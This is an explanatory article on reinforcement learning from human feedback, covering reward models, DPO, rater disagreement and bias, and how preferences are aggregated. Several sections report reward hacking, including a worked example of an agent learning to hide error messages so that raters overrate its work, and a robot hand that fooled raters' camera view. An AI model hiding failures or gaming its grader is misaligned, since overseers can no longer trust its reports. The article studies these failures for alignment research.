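# Human preference feedback and learned reward models as training signals for AI

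## How are human preferences turned into a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of which outputs are better. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second system, the reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict which outputs people would choose. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games. It became famous in late 2022, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had used RLHF to train it. Developers of leading chat assistants have used RLHF or a similar method ever since.

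The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A *rater* is a person who judges outputs for training, whether a paid annotator, an expert or a user. *Preference feedback* is raters' judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. The *true reward* is whatever the designers want maximised. They usually cannot compute it, so training instead maximises an imperfect score called the *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Much of the dispute about RLHF concerns how much the proxy reward differs from the true reward at the start, and how much that difference grows when a capable system optimises hard against the proxy.

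### Why designers ask for comparisons

Nobody knows how to write many ordinary goals as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation will often produce behaviour that maximises the formula without doing what the designer wanted. The quality of writing is also hard to capture in a formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that ROUGE, which automatically measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, correlates poorly with human judgements of quality. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has different faults, because the objective doesn't distinguish a made-up fact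 from an unexpected synonym, and the model learns to copy poor summaries as well as good ones.

RLHF rests on the claim that judging an output is often easier than producing it. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips. It is hard to see how a person would write a reward for a backflip or steer the robot through one. But a person can tell which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 such comparisons, made in under an hour.

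Judging is easier than producing only when the judge can see what matters, and the researchers ran into this limit in the same experiments. The standard rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for large torques, which the researchers removed because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback did not get past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two are confusing to watch.

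Raters can compare outputs in pairs or score each one, for example out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To remove the effect of human inconsistency, they also tested comparisons and exact scores supplied by a program that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies widely. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

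A comparison records which output won, but not by how much or why. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, reports that most large training pipelines nonetheless rely mainly on two-way choices. Its analysis of one dataset, HelpSteer3, found that scores and written comments added only modestly to what the choices already revealed about the raters' pooled preference. But the analysis only tested how well feedback recovers a preference, and the survey notes that more specific aims, such as finding the step where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, need richer feedback.

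### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a language model that has already learned to answer requests by imitating written examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this process that became standard, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The imitation data covered about 13,000 prompts. For a separate set of about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked four to nine sampled outputs at a time. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons.

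The reward model has to turn these choices into a number for any output, including outputs that no one has ranked. Designers usually link scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

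The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. Equal scores give an even split, a difference of 1 gives a 73% preference for the higher-scoring output, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings in the same way, to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the reward model, the trainers adjust its parameters so that the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

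$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point above response B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater also chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Widening the gap to two points changes these figures to 0.13 and 2.13, so the loss falls a little when the rater agrees with the model and rises more when the rater disagrees. If 73% of raters choose A, the average loss is 0.58 with a gap of one point, which is the minimum, and 0.66 with a gap of two. The fitted gap therefore measures how unevenly raters split between the two responses.

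The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. They also found that the pairs of responses from one ranking are so alike that shuffling all the pairs into a single pool made the reward model overfit in one pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this overfitting.

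The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The comparisons also don't show whether a score of 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another.

The formula also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways this assumption fails. People's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Raters also differ from one another, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types of rater. A 73% majority for A could come from a population that mildly and inconsistently favours A, or from two groups, each certain of its answer. In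 both cases, the formula gives A a score one point higher. Christiano and colleagues addressed a smaller problem by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people still make mistakes when one option is far better.

### Training the policy against the reward model

Once the reward model is fixed, training no longer needs a rater for each output. The policy receives a prompt and writes an output, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy in small steps, making outputs that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. Lambert (2025) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. Each episode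 consists of one prompt and one complete output, and the reward usually applies to the output as a whole.

Without any restraint the policy would move towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including text unlike anything the raters saw. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy π is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

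where x is a prompt, y an output, π_ref the starting policy and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, D_KL, is the average, over outputs from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. Its unit is the nat. Zero nats means no change, and one nat means that the trained policy's outputs have become about 2.7 times more probable in the typical case. In practice the trainers dock the penalty from each output's score. With β at 0.1, an output that has become 148 times more probable (a logarithm of 5) loses half a point.

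Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Keeping outputs close guards against *overoptimisation*, which is training past the point where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

How firmly the penalty holds depends on β, and the mathematics makes the dependence plain. The policy that maximises the objective exactly is

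$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. An extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds against a rival by e^{1/β}. That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the reward model overrates some output by a point, the mistake is a nudge in the one case and close to decisive in the other. The penalty limits how far the policy travels on a wrong score. It does nothing to correct the score.

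### Best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimisation

A designer can use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling the unchanged policy writes n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. This costs n times as much computation per answer. It also has a convenient property: provided that outputs do not tie or repeat, its distance from the starting policy does not depend on the prompt or the reward model. Picking the best of n makes an output at the u-th fraction of the ranking n·u^(n−1) times more probable than before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

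$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is only 5.9. Because best-of-n applies a mild and exactly known amount of optimisation, it is a useful baseline in experiments. Developers also train models on the highest-scoring samples. Lambert and Timbers (2026) note in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that Meta's 2024 recipe for Llama 3 ran for six rounds in which the reward model was used only to filter samples, not for reinforcement learning.

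Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which is very expensive to estimate, but it is the same for all outputs to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no reward model:

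$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where y_w is the output the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. Training raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. With β at 0.1, a policy that has raised the log-probability of the chosen output by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5 has an implied score difference of 1, the familiar 73%.

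Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as good at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO is also much simpler to run, and many open models adopted it from late 2023. It still relies on a proxy for human preferences, but the proxy is now part of the policy, fitted to the same choices under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it gets no feedback on the new kinds of output that the policy comes to favour. They add that its KL constraint holds only at the ideal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there.

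### Three founding papers

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the approach was practical, because their agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Earlier work had learned from human ratings in much simpler settings, but using a person directly as the reward is impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The raters, mostly contractors, compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The agents learned a good deal on most games, and on some they equalled or beat conventional training.

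Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in 2020, using summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback over human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred a larger feedback-trained model's summaries over the human-written ones about 65% of the time. This is good evidence that people can recognise when a summary is better than the training examples, and that a policy can learn to write such summaries.

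In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. Raters preferred outputs from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores fell on several standard language benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

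### Preference feedback in 2026

In 2022 the reward model was the centre of the process. Lambert now describes it as one part of post-training, the work done on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model first learns the format by imitating good answers. Preference feedback shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. The newest part is reinforcement learning on *verifiable rewards*, which a program computes with a check such as running a unit test, comparing the output with a known answer or checking a proof. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped to write, used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

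Training shifted towards problems with checkable answers in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model mainly through large-scale training on such problems. DeepSeek used preference reward models in the final stage to refine the model's general behaviour. By 2026, according to Lambert and Timbers, several developers were training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them.

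Preference feedback is still used because many requests have no single correct answer to check against. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts in the InstructGPT data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even when correctness can be checked, a designer must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

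An AI judge falls between these. It is a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of a human rater. Developers often give it a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and combine its verdicts into one reward. The criteria are easier to inspect than a single learned score, but they are still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the version from before the training, while judges without the rubric had the opposite preference. Anything that assigns the reward, whether a reward model, an AI judge or a program, is called a *grader*.

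### Where the signal can go wrong

A score that began as someone's preference has passed through three gaps by the time it shapes a policy.

What raters choose can differ from what people want. Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with raters because raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers thought were poor. The InstructGPT raters had to guess what a stranger meant by a prompt. They also put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, although the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the models had mostly learned the preferences of their raters and of the researchers who wrote the instructions.

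The reward model also predicts raters' choices imperfectly. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. This is near the best one could expect, since the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But averages over typical pairs do not show which pairs the reward model gets wrong, or whether its mistakes are biased in one direction.

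A reward model can become less reliable as a policy is optimised against it, because training moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent when the raters did their work. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and did not update the learned reward afterwards, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program generated the labels in that test from the true reward without error, so better raters would not have helped, but collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed did.

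## How well do human comparisons measure what people want?

In the Pong experiment, a program supplied the labels and never made a mistake, but human raters typically disagree with one another on about a quarter of comparisons. The data doesn't record which choices were careless, which followed a bias most people share, and which came from someone who wanted something different.

### How often raters agree

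The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without the screening test that the first had passed, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening brought no visible gain in consistency. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, gives a range of 63% to 77% across three early projects, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

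How often raters agree depends heavily on which outputs they are comparing. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which set a weaker model's summary against a human-written one, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, where both summaries came from the same trained policy. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Hard pairs matter more as training goes on, because raters then have to choose between outputs of one fairly competent policy.

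Asking people to pick from more options lowers agreement further. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers chose the same option out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of questions about sentiment and 46% of those about summaries.

Recent studies show that experts still disagree when they rate subjective qualities. These studies usually report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two clinically trained experts rate chatbot replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed, 0.69 on how much it reframed, and lower still on how much it endorsed. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) recruited three experts for each of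 four communities to judge which responses suited that community, and found only moderate agreement. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts made 1,050 annotations each. The experts mostly agreed, but their disagreements seemed reasonable enough that the paper advises against treating expert labels as ground truth.

The level of agreement depends in large part on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people sorted texts into categories. The agreement statistic averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

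Researchers can also check a rater's consistency by asking the same question twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which studies how alike language models' answers are, showed raters some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. In 16 of 24 cases the rater gave the same score for overall similarity on a five-point scale, and no score moved by more than one point. For similarity of meaning, raters repeated their scores in 19 of 24 cases, but agreement between different raters was only 0.33. The sample is tiny and the ratings concern similarity, not preference, but the results suggest that people can be consistent in their own judgments while using different standards from one another.

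Judgements about values seem less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets of ratings of AI outputs. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that those raters' answers had a different average from everyone else's, because removing answers scattered around the same average should have left the ratings roughly unchanged on average.

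Ghafouri and colleagues connect this to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when interviewers came back months later. They had no opinion but gave an answer anyway. Other people have relevant concerns but form a preference on the spot, so changing the wording or order changes their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they have doubts about judgements of qualities such as harm, political neutrality and appropriateness.

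Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold to their choices. Fifty online workers compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly displayed the rejected response as the one they had picked. The workers noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One worker chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment is a good reason to distrust raters' explanations of their own choices, but the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate for real labels, because ordinary annotation software does not swap answers. The same study provides more direct evidence about labels, since these workers matched the existing ones in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, just 56.1%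 of the time.

### Noise and shared bias

Some of this disagreement does little harm. Suppose every comparison had one right answer and each rater missed it independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 72% would mean that each is right about 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time and match a fourth person's choice 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar improvement when they took the majority choice of three labellers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Much of the disagreement about summaries therefore behaved like random noise.

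A reward model averages over labels even when each pair has only one, because it fits one function to thousands of similar pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with enough data, the fitted scores rank options by their average value to the raters if the noise is independent and has the same well-behaved distribution for every option.

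Random labeling errors shrink the gaps between scores. If 30% of labels flip at random, a pair that raters split 73 to 27 appears in the data as 59 to 41, and the score difference falls from 1 to 0.37. Wu found a similar effect after deliberately reversing some of the HH-RLHF labels used to train reward models. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

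Labeling errors did more damage when they fell on close comparisons than on clear ones. With 30% of labels wrong, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs when the errors were on the closest comparisons, and on 23% when they were on the clearest. People presumably make mistakes most often on close comparisons, so real errors are likely to resemble the more damaging kind.

Pooled judgement can also correct individual labels. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then reversing every label that didn't match the reward model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. Models trained by DPO on the corrected labels beat their starting model 55.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 51.0% for the original labels, and 60.2% of the time on TL;DR, compared with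 59.4%. Many of the reversed labels were probably mistakes, but some may have been minority opinions, which the procedure would also erase.

More data doesn't help when raters err in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several language models to answer assertively or cautiously and kept the instruction hidden from the raters. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, with directions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers with a factual error was:

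| Tone of the answers | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most, and the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. Hiring ten times as many crowdworkers would only have made the 2.2% figure more precise. The researchers knew what the study was testing and do not claim that their labels are strictly unbiased, but bias in those labels is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

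Overall ratings had a similar weakness. A separate group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request counted for much less. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused which. First impressions also affected how crowdworkers judged specific qualities. When the researchers showed an answer written for a different prompt, crowdworkers marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, even though its facts hadn't changed. Training on such labels rewards answers for sounding confident, even when they are wrong.

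Agreement rates cannot expose this kind of bias, since raters who share it will agree with one another. Testing the finished model on the same raters cannot expose it either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls that practice "perilous" because it shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what the designers care about.

### Errors that raters miss

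People miss some errors because they are careless or swayed by tone, and others because the errors are hard to find. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. They also cite work in which people overlooked security vulnerabilities that an AI coding assistant had introduced.

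The survey sorts the limits of RLHF into two kinds. It calls a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could reasonably address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The limits that come from raters and their feedback are these:

| Where the limit arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Who the raters are | Unrepresentative selection; harmful biases and opinions; raters who poison the data on purpose | |
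| What raters can judge | Slips from lack of time, attention or care; seeing only part of the situation | Tasks too difficult to evaluate; outputs that mislead the rater |
| The data | Examples that differ from real use | Limited budgets, which force a trade-off between cost and quality |
| The form of the feedback | | A trade-off between rich feedback and quick feedback |
| Turning feedback into one score | | One person's values may not fit a reward function; a single function cannot represent a diverse society |

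Casper and colleagues describe the division between tractable and fundamental problems as soft. Even the tractable problems involve choices, such as whom to hire as raters. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements, which builds the researchers' views into the labels. About half of those raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34.

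### When raters see only part of the work

A rater with perfect judgement can still reward the wrong thing if the evidence is incomplete. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using comparisons from people who watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, which looked the same on the screen.

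Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming a nearly ideal rater. The rater sees a record of what the agent did, forms beliefs about what might have produced it, and tends to prefer whichever record has the higher expected value given those beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater on average.

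Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers. An agent has to install software, and attempts succeed half the time. Success is worth 6, failure −4 and not trying 0. The agent can also switch off error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −5 because the user discovers it later. The rater sees only the log. A successful installation always prints a message. An empty log could mean that the agent never tried or that it failed silently, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it failed silently. The rater therefore values an empty log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

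| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Installs with normal messages | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75 |

Installing normally is the best policy, but hiding errors gets the highest score. Normal messages would score higher only if the rater believed there was a more than 80% chance that an empty log meant silent failure. This can happen without anyone intending deception, because the agent only has to try both methods and receive the scores.

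Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the truly best policy, the trained policy looks better overall and makes the rater overestimate its work more. In its counterpart, *overjustification*, the trained policy makes the rater underestimate its work less than the best policy would, but does less valuable work. Suppose an installer prints nothing when it succeeds. A suspicious rater takes the empty log as a sign that the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to turn on long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read. If the rater is very trusting, the agent can skip the installation and still get the credit.

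The paper's main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In these cases, if RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same reasoning applies to DPO.

Lang and colleagues tested whether telling the learning algorithm what the rater could and couldn't see would fix this, using four toy cases with simulated raters in which standard RLHF had failed. The corrected version found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. It failed in a version of the error-hiding example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent hid its errors. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the rater values these two outcomes differently, and a reward function that strongly favours hiding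 errors fits the data perfectly. In practice, designers also wouldn't know the raters' beliefs. Showing raters more of the work is safer where practical, and Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few full inspections with partial ones that take less effort.

### One score for people who disagree

When raters want different things, the reward model still produces one score per output, so it has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the rater's identity. Other examples include the rater's mood and the instructions they were following.

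With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula provably combines preferences by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. When the loss is lowest, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an option's score raises its predicted chance of beating every rival, so the scores rank the options by their actual average win rates.

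Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and the other 45% rank them B over C over A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

B ranks first, although 55% of raters prefer A to B. Fitting the formula to these figures gives B a score about half a point higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 63% of raters will choose B over A, when only 45% do. If the designers drop C from the data, A ranks first.

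B is a reasonable winner, since everyone ranks it first or second while 45% of raters put A last, and many people would call B the fairer compromise. The dependence on C is harder to defend, because C is nobody's favourite answer, yet including it decides which group gets its way. In practice, the mix of outputs that raters compare depends on what the policy happens to produce and what the designers happen to sample, so the designers may settle such a conflict without knowing it exists.

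The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 55% who favour A claimed to prefer A to C and C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.45, C's would be 0.50, and A would rank first with 0.55.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but hurts poorer students a lot. In a numerical example from Casper and colleagues, one option always looks worth 1 to the rater, while another looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. The first wins 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average.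 Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on information missing from the data, such as a user's income, comparisons do not always contain enough information to recover the average value of each option. A better fitting method therefore can't solve the problem in general.

A single company's dataset can also mix judgments made under different instructions. Raters labelled half of HH-RLHF for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the whole set isn't given the instruction behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels and 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness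 labels. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects the choice. Judging outputs by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points compared with the ordinary combined model. This method makes the conflict visible, but someone still has to decide to prioritize caution.

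### Telling wants from mistakes

A rater who keeps choosing the more assertive answer may like assertiveness, or may want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. The labels are the same in both cases, but a designer should satisfy the preference in the first case and correct for the mistake in the second.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More data does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in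 every situation.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity fails here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and is perfectly irrational.

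A short program could construct any of these accounts from a description of the behaviour. A believable account, with human wants and biases, takes more work to specify. It also has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which the person's wants are reversed and they plan as if they wanted the opposite. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem because what counts as simple depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their results about it semi-formal.

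Inferring what people want from their choices requires an assumption about how people err, which the choices themselves cannot confirm. RLHF already makes such an assumption by using the Bradley–Terry model, which treats errors as random and more common when two options are close in value. Lang and colleagues note that if this is true and raters see everything relevant, the choice probabilities determine the value of every outcome up to an added constant. But the reward model treats any error that isn't random as something people want, so the crowdworkers' trust in assertive answers would become part of the reward along with their real preferences.

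Designers can make better assumptions, for example that a person's judgement after checking the facts is closer to what they want than their judgement before. Comparing crowdworkers with people who checked more carefully relies on this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must share many such assumptions. Designers still have to choose which ones to build into the training.

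### Are preferences the right target?

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a perfect record of people's preferences would be the wrong target for AI systems. In their view, people build preferences from values and reasons, which sometimes don't determine which option they prefer. Someone choosing between two careers may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either, so a forced comparison would record a ranking that doesn't exist. Preferences also change over time, people can adapt them to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and some preferences are for harming others.

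*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system could satisfy them by changing what they want. Someone measuring only satisfaction could not tell this apart from good service.

Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They also give the best defence of preference feedback, which is that raters in RLHF usually answer narrow questions, such as which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they want for their own lives. On this view, the comparisons are evidence about the standard the AI should meet. Tan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in limited settings such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where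 people know how to weigh cost against quality or correctness against length. They doubt that such scores carry over to other settings or can guide an assistant that works with someone for years.

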